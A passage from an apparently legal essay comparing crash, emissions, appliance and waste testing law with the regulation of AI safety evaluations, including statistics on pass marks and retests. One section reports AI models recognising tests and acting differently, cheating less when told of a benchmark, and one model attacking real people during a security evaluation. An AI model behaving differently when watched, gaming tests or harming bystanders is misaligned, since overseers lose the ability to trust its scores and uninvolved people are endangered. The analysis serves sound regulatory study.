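Laboratories then have to show that their own dummy works. They drop its head, bend its neck and strike its chest, typically just before and just after the crash test, and check that each response falls within a set range. To set the ranges for one instrumented lower leg, NHTSA tested samples from several manufacturers three times each, averaged the responses and allowed 10% above or below the average.

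Two legs at opposite ends of such a range would differ by 22%, so the agency has substituted a stated tolerance for the "identical results" in the court's definition. Probably no physical instrument could do better. NHTSA also checks "biofidelity", or how closely the dummy's response matches a human body's, which bears on the validity question the court left open.

### How the head injury score magnifies small differences

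Standard 208 now uses a measure called the head injury criterion (HIC), with a limit of 700 for an adult dummy. The formula is:

HIC = maximum of { (t₂ − t₁) × [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the dummy's head in g, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time interval in seconds. A computer averages the acceleration over the interval, raises the average to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the interval's length. It does this for every possible interval of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the highest value.

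Suppose the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds. The score is 60^2.5 × 0.015, or about 418, which passes comfortably. Raising the acceleration by a third, to 80 g, more than doubles the score to about 859, which fails.

Errors in the instrument are magnified in the same way. A constant 70 g for 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 615. If the covering on another dummy's head made the same crash register as 77 g, the score would be about 780, so a 10% difference in the dummies' readings would turn a pass into a clear failure. This sensitivity is partly why the looseness of J963 mattered so much.

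### A test can be objective and still impracticable

In a later case, the requirement that standards be "practicable" protected makers, though the requirement that they be "objective" did not. Standard 121 required trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 mph within a set distance on surfaces with a stated "skid number", a measure of friction that is 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. Truck makers complained that the friction of any real surface changes with time and use.

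In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit applied the *Chrysler* definition and held that the test was objective, because anyone who duplicated the road surface exactly would get the same results, however hard that was to do. But it held that the test was not practicable. A manufacturer that could not keep its track at a skid number of exactly 75 would have to test on a slicker road and overbuild its brakes to be sure of passing. The official skid numbers also assumed a tyre that was no longer made.

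NHTSA answered that it tested on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85, which gave makers a margin. Like the Sixth Circuit in *Chrysler*, the court refused to rely on this informal assurance. It held that makers were entitled to criteria they could "rely upon with certainty". It noted of a related promise that later officials might take a different view. The agency can also lose a case because its published test has gaps, as it did in *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), which concerned fair notice.

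The overbuilt brakes were dangerous. NHTSA had lengthened the permitted stopping distance in stages from 217 feet to 293, largely because production varied; General Motors reported that similar trucks could differ by as much as 20%. To be sure that every truck passed, makers fitted very powerful front brakes and relied on antilock devices to keep the wheels from locking. A truck with strong front brakes and no working antilock could swerve or jackknife, and when one trucking company checked its trailers, 65% of the antilock devices were malfunctioning. The court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances until NHTSA had better evidence that the new systems were safe.

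An AI developer might react similarly to an unpredictable test. If it could not predict how its model would score on refusing dangerous requests, it might train the model to refuse far more than the law required, including many harmless questions.

### Automatic braking: a score for a perception system

Crash dummies measure what happens to a body in a crash, while Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, tests whether a car's sensors and software can recognise a hazard and brake for it. This makes it the car standard closest to an AI evaluation. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

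On a test track, the car drives at up to 100 km/h towards an imitation vehicle, or more slowly towards a pedestrian mannequin, and must not touch it. Some pedestrian tests are run in the dark. Two more tests check that the car does not brake when there is no hazard, so a maker cannot pass with a car that brakes at everything. These serve the same purpose as the questions in China's standard that a model ought to answer. Separately, the braking system must operate at speeds up to 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. No track test covers speeds between 100 and 145 km/h, so in that range a maker has to rely on the plain meaning of "imminent", which NHTSA declined to define.

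Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider. Their trade association pointed out that in the agency's 2023 research, only one vehicle avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even it didn't do so on every run of the hardest test. In other tests on three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers about 1.7 metres in that time, which could determine whether it touches the target.

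The makers wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. They noted that the standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts at some tests. They also argued that results from ordinary brake tests don't predict how well a system will perform if it must first detect the hazard.

NHTSA refused both requests in its November 2024 notice of the same title. It reasoned that variation between cars of one model is the maker's responsibility, that the rule specifies all the test conditions a maker needs to know, and that the technology was improving quickly. When an insurers' institute tested vehicles at 70 km/h, the share that avoided the target on every run had risen from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

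The choice of rule makes a large difference for a system that sometimes fails. Suppose a car has a 95% chance of stopping in time on any run, and the runs are independent. It would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 99.6% of the time, but a rule requiring ten runs without contact only about 60% of the time.

Standard 127 does not limit how many runs NHTSA may do on one car. When carmakers objected that endless testing could wear out the brakes, NHTSA replied that it would not use the test that way. That answer resembles the assurances the courts rejected in *Chrysler* and *Paccar*, and it is a weak point in an otherwise detailed procedure.

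No court has ruled on it. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The court put the case on hold that February while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency also wants to clarify how far the test speeds may vary and to add a procedure to check that the system detects its own malfunctions. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently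 avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, which supports some of what the makers argued in 2024. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

Nearly all new light vehicles have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty makers have completed a voluntary pledge to fit it. The dispute is over how well the systems must perform. NHTSA will have to answer the same question for self-driving cars. According to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, tests for these cars are expected to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

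### Would an AI evaluation count as objective?

*Chrysler* interprets a statute about cars and does not bind a regulator of AI. But if a model passed its developer's own test and then failed the official one, the developer would have the same complaint as the carmakers. Suppose testers send a model a thousand dangerous requests, and a grader decides whether each answer gives real help.

This evaluation does not meet the demand for identical results, because a model's outputs vary between runs. A regulator could reduce the variation by fixing the software, hardware and other conditions. *Paccar* suggests that such conditions would be objective even if they were hard to maintain. But the laboratory might then only repeat one arbitrary set of answers. NHTSA's approach to dummies seems better suited. Under that approach, the regulator would average results over many runs and publish how far two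 laboratories' averages may differ.

The procedure can show compliance decisively only if it is complete enough. If the law leaves elicitation to the testers, their choices affect the score, just as the stiffness of the dummy's neck affected its head. China's Appendix B has this weakness because it leaves even the questions to each assessor. Like J963, it is a guide that different people will use to build different instruments, and I doubt it would have satisfied the Sixth Circuit.

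Whether an AI evaluation meets the demand for instrument readings depends on the grader. A program that compares answers with a key meets it. Under the court's footnote, so does a person who checks something beyond dispute, such as whether a model opened a forbidden file. A person who decides whether an answer gives "real help" to a weapon-maker is offering an opinion. A language model used as a grader is harder to classify because it returns a mark like an instrument but applies a loosely worded standard, as a person would, and its owner may change the model between tests.

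A fixed grader could solve much of this. The regulator would keep one exact version of the grading model, its instructions and its software, and configure them so that the same answer gets the same mark in every laboratory. It would have to own or freely license that version, since a commercial model can disappear from the market, as the tyre in *Paccar* did. Laboratories could also check the grader before and after each evaluation on a set of answers that experts had already marked, much as crash-test laboratories drop a dummy's head before and after a crash.

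With those precautions, a court applying *Chrysler* might well accept the grader as an instrument. It would still have to deal with how much the tested model's answers vary and with any freedom left to the testers. A fixed grader can also make the same mistake every time, for example by marking a vague and useless answer as dangerous. A developer could not use *Chrysler* to challenge such a mistake, because the court never decided whether the dummy was a good model of a human being.

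Judge Miller would presumably have called the evaluation objective if it produced a number. That standard is too low for a test that can keep a product off the market, but his view of timing would suit AI well. A legislature could set the limit now, require developers to help build the test, and make the limit binding only after the regulator has published a complete procedure and given developers reasonable time to use it.

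## Emissions cycles and appliance labels: when the test departs from real use

*Chrysler* left open whether a test must also reflect real use. Courts have since faced that question over tests of car exhaust and household appliances, because a car can emit much less pollution on laboratory rollers than on a road, and a vacuum cleaner can perform better with an empty bag than with a full one.

### From a speed trace to grams per kilometre

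A driving cycle is a list of speeds, one for each second of a test. A technician straps the car down with its driven wheels on rollers, which resist the wheels about as much as air and tyre friction would on a road. A driver follows the prescribed speed on a screen and tries to stay within 2 km/h of it. Meanwhile, the laboratory mixes the exhaust with clean air, keeps the mixture flowing at a steady rate, and collects a small, constant share of it in bags.

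When the cycle ends, the laboratory measures the concentration of each pollutant in the bags and calculates:

grams per kilometre = (V × ρ × C) / d

Here V is the total volume of diluted exhaust in litres, ρ is the pollutant's density in grams per litre, C is its share of the mixture by volume, and d is the distance in kilometres. Suppose a diesel car produces 150,000 litres of diluted exhaust over 11 km, and the bags contain 2.5 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, with a density of 2.05 grams per litre. The car has emitted about 0.77 grams, or 70 milligrams per kilometre, and it meets the EU's Euro 6 limit of 80. (The official calculation also corrects for humidity.)

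Two laboratories that follow this procedure should get similar results, because it fixes the speed, gear changes, fuel and temperature range. But an engineer can design for each of these fixed details. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU began to phase out in 2017, lasted just under 20 minutes and took a slow 26 seconds to bring the car from rest to 50 km/h. The car stood still for about a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saved far more fuel in the test than on a country road. Laboratories ran the test at 20 to 30°C. An engineer could therefore make the engine clean under gentle loads in mild weather and favour fuel economy or power in all other conditions.

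### The gap between laboratory and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with records from drivers and leasing companies across Europe. It found that new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and that by 2015 the gap had grown to about 42%. The gap grew because makers had become better at getting low results on the test, since driving habits can't have changed enough in 14 years to explain the increase.

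The gap was much larger for nitrogen oxides. In 2014 the same group published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times the Euro 6 limit.

The EU responded by requiring new models, from September 2017, to be tested on a longer and more dynamic laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The gap between test results and real-world emissions narrowed but did not close. Readings the European Commission collected from fuel meters built into cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their WLTP figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their WLTP figures, mainly because owners charged them far less often than assumed in the test procedure.

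The EU also took the test for nitrogen oxides out of the laboratory. A technician fits portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on a motorway. Nobody can repeat such a trip exactly, because traffic and weather change. Under the regulation, a trip therefore counts only if temperature, altitude and driving style stay within set limits.

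The laboratory cycle prescribes one set of conditions, whereas the road test prescribes a range and requires the car to pass anywhere within it. Makers can no longer tune a car for a single speed trace, but they also cannot predict the exact result, so they asked for an allowance to compensate.

### The conformity factor and the three cities

The allowance is called a conformity factor, the number by which the law multiplies the laboratory limit to get the limit on the road. For nitrogen oxides, the Commission set it at 2.1 from 2017, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km could emit up to 168 mg/km in the road test. From 2020, new models had to meet a factor of 1.5, or 120 mg/km. The Commission justified the remaining 50% margin over the laboratory limit as an allowance for the error of portable instruments. Most of the difference between the two factors was meant to give makers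 time to redesign their cars.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to clean up their air, asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors. In December 2018 the court, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice on points of law, ruled for the cities. The European Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 in a 2007 regulation and had let the Commission settle only less essential details, such as test procedures. The judges held that the Commission had in effect changed the limit itself by letting cars emit 168 in the test that mattered most. They left the factors in force for a time so that the Commission could replace them.

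The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022 because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors. The General Court's reasoning no longer has legal force, but the problem it identified applies to any law that sets a limit and leaves the testing rules to a regulator. If a statute allows an AI model to fail at most 2% of a set of safety tasks, and a regulator then doubles that figure for tests in realistic conditions, someone will argue that the regulator has rewritten the statute.

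The cities' argument could also have worked against them. A limit of 80 on a gentle test cycle is hard to compare with a limit of 168 on a real road, and for many diesel cars of the time the road limit was much stricter. If the judges had struck out the factors at once, the road test would have had either no usable pass mark or one that few diesel cars could meet.

### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

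Five weeks before it ruled for the cities, the General Court had annulled another of the Commission's rules for a similar reason. This one governed the energy labels that vacuum cleaners had carried in the EU since September 2014. An EU directive required labels to tell buyers how much energy a product consumes "during use", but the Commission's regulation had laboratories test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust receptacle.

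Dyson makes bagless vacuum cleaners that spin the dust out of the air. It maintained that they perform equally well empty or loaded, while a machine with a bag loses suction as dust clogs it. By its account, testing with no dust inside overstated the performance of competitors' machines without understating that of its own.

Dyson at first lost its challenge to the EU regulation on energy labelling for vacuum cleaners. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *Dyson’s action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015), the judges accepted that dust reduces a cleaner's performance, but held that the Commission could not use a dust-loaded test because none was reliable, accurate and reproducible. Dyson had not shown that different laboratories could get the same results from a single sample.

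The Court of Justice reversed that decision in 2017, finding that the General Court had misread Dyson's evidence. Bion reported in *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case* that the General Court had treated Dyson as relying on a test in a single laboratory when Dyson had pointed to more. The Court of Justice also held that the Commission had to measure performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, with the receptacle filled to some level, while taking into account the scientific validity of the results. It sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether a dust-loaded test could be reproducible.

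The General Court read the 2017 judgment as setting two conditions, that the receptacle contain some dust and that the method be scientifically sound. The Commission's vacuum cleaner test failed the first, which was enough to annul the regulation, so the court did not decide the second. The General Court of the European Union's *General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2018) explains that the whole regulation had to be annulled because the method of calculation could not be separated from the rest. Vacuum cleaners lost their energy label in January 2019.

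Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages, and in this last round the judges finally looked closely at the dust-loaded test. Their judgment, the General Court of the European Union's *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), describes how a laboratory fed test dust into the machine until an indicator signalled that the receptacle was full, the pressure inside dropped by 40%, or the dust reached 100 grams per litre of the receptacle's usable volume.

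Each of these stopping points is sensible, but they can occur at very different amounts of dust. Take three machines with two-litre receptacles. The first has no indicator and a filter that barely clogs, so it stops at 200 grams. The second loses 40% of its pressure after 80 grams. The third has an indicator that comes on at 120 grams. All three are officially "loaded", so a buyer comparing their labels would be comparing machines in three different states. The explanatory note to the test stated that it did not represent any specific point of filling. The judges concluded that the test could show how one machine's performance declined as it filled, but could not be used to rank different models, which is the purpose of a label.

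Later evidence supported the Commission's doubts. In 2019 the European standards body CENELEC reported on a round-robin trial, in which several laboratories test the same sample in turn. Results varied more between laboratories as the amount of dust increased. A review for the Commission that year added that a loaded machine picks up less dust but also tends to draw less electricity, so its efficiency falls less than the loss of suction suggests.

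Dyson reasonably replied that the Commission had itself adopted the test it called unreliable, in a companion regulation on the durability of vacuum cleaners. The judges answered that the test could be good enough for durability even if it was too weak for energy labels, because the durability rule only concerns whether a machine outlasts a fixed threshold and doesn't need the relation between suction and energy.

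The General Court of the European Union dismissed Dyson's claim in *Energy consumption of cyclonic bagless vacuum cleaners* (2021). It found that the Commission had broken the law, but excusably. There were "legitimate doubts" about the alternative test, and the Commission could not wait for the engineers to finish because its power to make labelling rules ran for only five years. The court concluded that the Commission had acted as could be expected of an authority "exercising ordinary care and diligence". Dyson appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2024.

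The directive required a realistic test and the Commission's own rules required a reproducible one, but in 2013 the Commission had doubts about every realistic test. Under the 2018 judgment, a regulator in that position may not simply drop realism. It has to improve the realistic test, postpone the rule, or ask the legislature to change the statute, as Dyson argued the Commission should have done.

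The Dyson ruling depended on the words "during use". The cigarette limits survived in 2022 despite the unrealistic smoking machine, but in that case the Parliament and the member states had written the test method into the directive themselves. An EU legislature that names its own test therefore runs less legal risk than a Commission that chooses one to implement the legislature's requirement. An AI law that required safety "in actual use" and left the choice of benchmark to a regulator would invite a challenge like Dyson's.

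### Leaching tests and the rational relationship

US courts reach a similar result without a phrase like "during use", because arbitrary-and-capricious review lets them ask whether a test bears any relation to the thing it is applied to. Two cases in the federal appeals court in Washington concerned a laboratory test for hazardous waste, the toxicity characteristic leaching procedure. A laboratory crushes the waste, adds twenty times its weight in mild acid, tumbles the mixture for about 18 hours and measures what has dissolved. The acid simulates the water in a municipal rubbish dump, which rotting food and paper make acidic.

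*Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. EPA* (1998) was about the used linings of aluminium smelting pots, which contain cyanide, fluoride and arsenic. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required producers to treat the linings until a sample passed the leaching test. One company treated most of the country's linings and buried the residue in a site of its own, with no household rubbish. The strongly alkaline liquid there dissolved far more arsenic and fluoride than the test had predicted.

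EPA knew this and kept the test. The court struck down the treatment standard, holding that an agency acts arbitrarily if its model "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent". The test used the wrong liquid, acid, and nobody had to show that laboratories disagreed about the results.

In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2000), the same court considered the same test for two other kinds of waste. It upheld the test for mineral-processing waste because EPA had evidence that some of it had gone to municipal dumps. The court struck down the test only for waste from old plants that made gas from coal, since EPA had no such evidence for it.

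The court asked EPA to show that each kind of waste might plausibly encounter the conditions simulated in the laboratory, and not to ignore its own measurements when they contradicted the test. It did not ask for a perfect model. An AI regulator could fairly easily meet the first demand for a public chatbot tested on the questions people ask chatbots, but would have more trouble if it applied the same questions to a model that only sorts invoices. The second demand gets harder to meet over time, because a regulator that collects incident reports will accumulate evidence about how well its benchmark predicts incidents.

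### Defeat devices

Unlike the waste in *Columbia Falls*, some products can react to being in a laboratory. When the Commission asked CENELEC in 2004 to develop tests for vacuum cleaners, it wanted methods that would ensure that cleaners "cannot be programmed to recognise and react to test cycles", in the General Court's words. The engineers later worried that a future machine might sense the test dust and change its power consumption.

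Carmakers had done something similar long before. In 1995 General Motors agreed to a settlement worth about $45 million over some 470,000 Cadillacs. The company had fitted a chip to stop the engines from stalling. The chip fed them extra fuel whenever the air conditioning or heating was on, which raised carbon monoxide well above the limit. The official test ran with these systems off. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims that their software saved fuel but increased emissions during steady motorway driving, which the test cycle hardly included.

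US and EU law both call such a feature a defeat device and define it in nearly the same words. The EU regulation defines it as an element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or any other parameter in order to change how some part of the emission control system works, and that makes the system less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes exceptions for features that protect the engine from damage, work only while the engine starts, or operate in conditions the official test substantially covers.

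Volkswagen's device was the clearest example. Its software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the official test, in which a car on rollers follows a set cycle of speeds while nobody turns the wheel. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them. The laboratory results were perfectly repeatable, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling nearly half a million cars in the United States that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

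The Court of Justice has since read the EU definition of a defeat device broadly. In *CLCV* (2020) it held that software in an engine's computer is an element of design, and that a device that improves emission control during approval tests is unlawful even if the improvement sometimes also occurs on the road. Three judgments in July 2022 extended this reading to software that ran exhaust gas recirculation, one of the emission controls, at full strength only when the outside air was between 15 and 33°C. The software did not detect tests, but laboratory temperatures fell within this "thermal window", and outdoor temperatures in Europe are outside it for much of the year. The court held that the software was a defeat device. It also held that the exception for engine protection covers only immediate risks that make the car dangerous to drive, and cannot apply to a device that would have to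 operate for most of the year.

Regulators also changed their tests. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, EPA told all makers that it might test their cars on additional driving cycles, without saying which. The Commission recommended that national authorities vary the standard test, for example by changing the temperature or the order of its parts, and look for jumps in emissions that had no physical explanation. EU makers now have to disclose the conditions under which their software changes emission control, and since 2020 authorities have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The official figure still comes from an announced, fixed cycle, and the varied tests check whether it holds under other conditions.

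### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test without a sensor, from the instructions and the task alone, for example when the scenario is oddly neat or contains a temptation too convenient to be real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

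A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audit of the model comes closer to measuring whether it acts. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how far any awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the transcripts reached the threshold for such a connection, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator needs that estimate most, because nobody could call software that activated on 43% of a car's trips a defeat device without measuring the exhaust.

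Experiments that change only what a model is told give a better idea of the effect, though their results so far conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task in which models tend to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single, very obvious trap.

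OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring improved its results a lot if the description was right and made them much worse if it was wrong. This may explain why the two results differ, since the line added to Fable's task also described what the benchmark measured.

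If Hsu and Arnesen are right, the comparison with Volkswagen is incomplete. A defeat device always makes a car look better in the laboratory, but a model that guesses wrongly what its testers want may look worse, so a safe product could fail. Wrong guesses about a test can also cause harm directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with it. In replications, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that such people were simulated.

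A legislature also cannot assume that a test will stay as valid as it was at the start. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

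Varied and unannounced tests should help with AI for the same reason as with cars. The best way to stop a model from recognising a test is to make it indistinguishable from real work, with long tasks, untidy files and live tools. But such tests are harder to repeat, which was also the problem with testing vacuum cleaners loaded with dust. One compromise, based on the road test for cars, is for the law to fix the range of conditions and the tester to choose a fresh task within it each time. This works only if the regulator has checked how much scores vary across that range, as CENELEC did with dust.

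### Behaviour that nobody designed

Engineers at Volkswagen wrote code that recognised the emissions test. An AI model can behave differently under evaluation without anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI having written such code, because the behaviour can arise in training, when a developer rewards the model for good results on many tasks that resemble tests. A definition copied from car law probably would not cover this.

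The EU's definition of a defeat device arguably covers an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The Court of Justice already treats software as an element of design, and a trained model is software that its developer built, chose and released. The phrase "any other parameter" is broad enough to include signs of a test in the text that a model reads. The judges in the thermal-window cases based their decisions on how the software worked on the road and didn't require proof that anyone had set out to deceive the laboratory. General Motors' chip, similarly, was installed to prevent stalling.

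But in all those cases an engineer had decided that a particular reading should change a particular control. The definition requires an element that senses something "for the purpose of" changing the control system, and it is hard to say whose purpose a learned habit serves. The element is also hard to identify, because the habit may be spread over billions of numerical settings that the model also uses to write and reason. An order to remove the device might therefore have no clear meaning. If the penalty were heavy, a US developer could also argue that it lacked fair notice that "design" included things it neither intended nor knew about.

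A legislature could make developers liable for differences between test and real use that they knew of or should have discovered. US law already applies a similar test to people who sell parts that bypass a car's emission controls. But a developer that audits its models carefully and publishes a figure such as 43% creates evidence against itself, while one that never looks can plead ignorance. A rule against models showing that they suspect a test would be worse, because developers could train them to stop mentioning it, and testers would lose their easiest way of noticing the problem.

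It seems better to regulate the difference between test and real use, whatever its cause, as the EU does with its conformity factor. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the risky requests in the official test, and the law allows a factor of 1.5 in use. If a sample of comparable requests from real users then shows a rate of 3.6%, the factor is 1.8 and the model fails. The regulator doesn't have to find a defeat device or prove a purpose, but it does have to obtain and grade real conversations, which raises privacy concerns. It also has to make sure that the two sets of requests are equally difficult. If they were not, a developer would have good grounds for complaint under *Columbia Falls*.

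This approach suits behaviour that shows up in ordinary use, such as careless actions or harmful advice, but not tests of a rare and dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon. A model that held back in the test might never receive a serious request of that kind in the conversations the regulator sampled, so its factor would look excellent.

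## Measurement error at the pass mark

Suppose a regulator samples 500 real requests to a model, finds 18 harmful answers and reports a failure rate of 3.6%. Another 500 requests to the same model could easily have produced 14 harmful answers, or 2.8%. If the legal limit is 3%, the model is unlawful on the first sample and lawful on the second. Every binding score has this problem near its pass mark, so legislators who make a score decisive also decide, knowingly or not, who bears the consequences of the errors.

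### Who pays for a wrong result

A product that is good enough can score below the mark, which is a false failure, and one that isn't can score above it, which is a false pass. A false failure causes the maker lost sales, delay and needless redesign, and leaves its customers without a product they should have had. A false pass harms the people the law was meant to protect.

Regulators will hear much more about false failures than false passes. A maker whose product wrongly fails usually suspects the error and can afford lawyers, but someone injured by a wrongly approved product can rarely trace the injury to a test score that was two points too high. As with face matching, reducing one type of error on a given test increases the other, and reducing both requires a longer or better test.

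### A test of 1,000 questions

Take a law under which a model must answer at least 90% of questions safely, and a tester who asks 1,000 of them, which is the mark and sample size of the main test in China's standard. Assume for now that each answer is independent of the others. A model's true rate is the share it would get right over an endless supply of such questions. If the true rate is p and the test has n questions, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution, with:

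average = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from the average. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% will average 900 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. About 95% of its scores will fall within two standard deviations of the average, between 881 and 919. If the pass mark is 900, the model has a roughly even chance of passing.

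| Model's true rate | Chance of passing if the mark is 900 | If the mark is 916 | If the mark is 884 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.9% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 90% | 52% | 5% | 96% |
| 92% | 99.2% | 70% | over 99.9% |

These figures use the normal approximation to the binomial distribution and are within one percentage point of the exact values. With the pass mark at 900, the test separates an 88% model from a 92% model well. The 88% model wrongly passes 2.9% of the time, and the 92% model wrongly fails 0.8% of the time. The test gives little information about models between 89% and 91%.

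The other two columns show the effect of a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score the tester requires. Suppose the legislature wants a model with a true rate of 90% or lower to pass no more than 5% of the time. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the tester should require 900 + 1.645 × 9.5, or about 916 right answers. A model with a true rate below 90% is even less likely to reach 916, so the 5% ceiling holds for those models too.

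If the legislature is more worried about false failures, it can subtract the same margin and accept 884. A model at or above 90% will then fail no more than 5% of the time.

Either guard band gives some models the wrong result. At 916, a model with a true rate of 92% complies with the law but fails about 30% of the time, and a developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true rate of about 93%. At 884, a model with a true rate of 88% doesn't comply but passes more than a third of the time. Raising the mark from 884 to 916 in effect shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer.

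More questions narrow the band, though slowly. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is 30 and the tester needs about 9,050 right answers, or 90.5% instead of 91.6%, so ten times as many questions cut the margin by about two-thirds.

### What retests do to the mark

A maker that has failed by bad luck deserves another chance, but if a rule allows unlimited attempts and counts the best one, a model below the pass mark can pass by repeated testing. A model with a true rate of 88% has a 2.9% chance of passing on each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.971¹⁰, or about 25%, and after about 25 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed.

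A guard band makes passing by retesting less likely, but still possible. At the stricter mark of 916, a model with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Retesting mainly helps models just below the mark. A model with a true rate of 86% would reach 900 only once or twice in 10,000 attempts.

Developers can get the benefit of a retest without asking for one. A company that trains 20 versions of a model, privately tests each on the official questions and submits the highest-scoring version has made 20 attempts at the test.

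The simplest remedy is to add the retest to the original result instead of replacing it. If a model that fails on 1,000 questions must then get 1,800 right out of the combined 2,000, the retest adds at most about 0.3 percentage points to the 88% model's chance of passing. Replacing the first result would roughly double that chance, to 5.7%. With pooling, a good model that was unlucky the first time can still pass. A 92% model that scored 895 would need 905 on its second set and would get it about 96% of the time. Under the table for medicine caps, each new group of 50 children is likewise added to the running total.

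If lawmakers prefer separate attempts, they should fix the number in advance and raise the pass mark to match. With five attempts, keeping the total risk of a false pass near 5% means limiting the risk on each attempt to about 1%, which requires a pass mark of about 922.

### Two error rates for voting machines

American election law deals with this problem by setting two rates. The Help America Vote Act of 2002, passed after the disputed 2000 presidential election, requires voting systems to meet the error rate in the Federal Election Commission standards in force at the time. That rate covers only errors the machine makes in counting ballots, not mistakes by voters.

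The standards set a target of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions (places where a voter can make a mark) and a maximum of one in 500,000 for testing. A laboratory could hardly confirm the target directly, because it would need about 30 million readings without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate met it.

The procedure instead asks which of the two rates better explains what the laboratory sees. A machine at the target rate gets through n positions without an error with a probability of about e^(−n/10,000,000), and a machine at the maximum rate with a probability of about e^(−n/500,000). The tester accepts the machine once the clean run is 19 times as likely from the better machine as from the worse one, since 19 to 1 is the same as 95% to 5%. This happens when:

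n × (1/500,000 − 1/10,000,000) = ln 19

A machine that makes no errors passes after about 1.55 million positions. An error is 20 times as likely from the worse machine, so a machine that makes one must continue to about 3.13 million positions in total. If the error comes within roughly the first 27,000, the machine fails at once.

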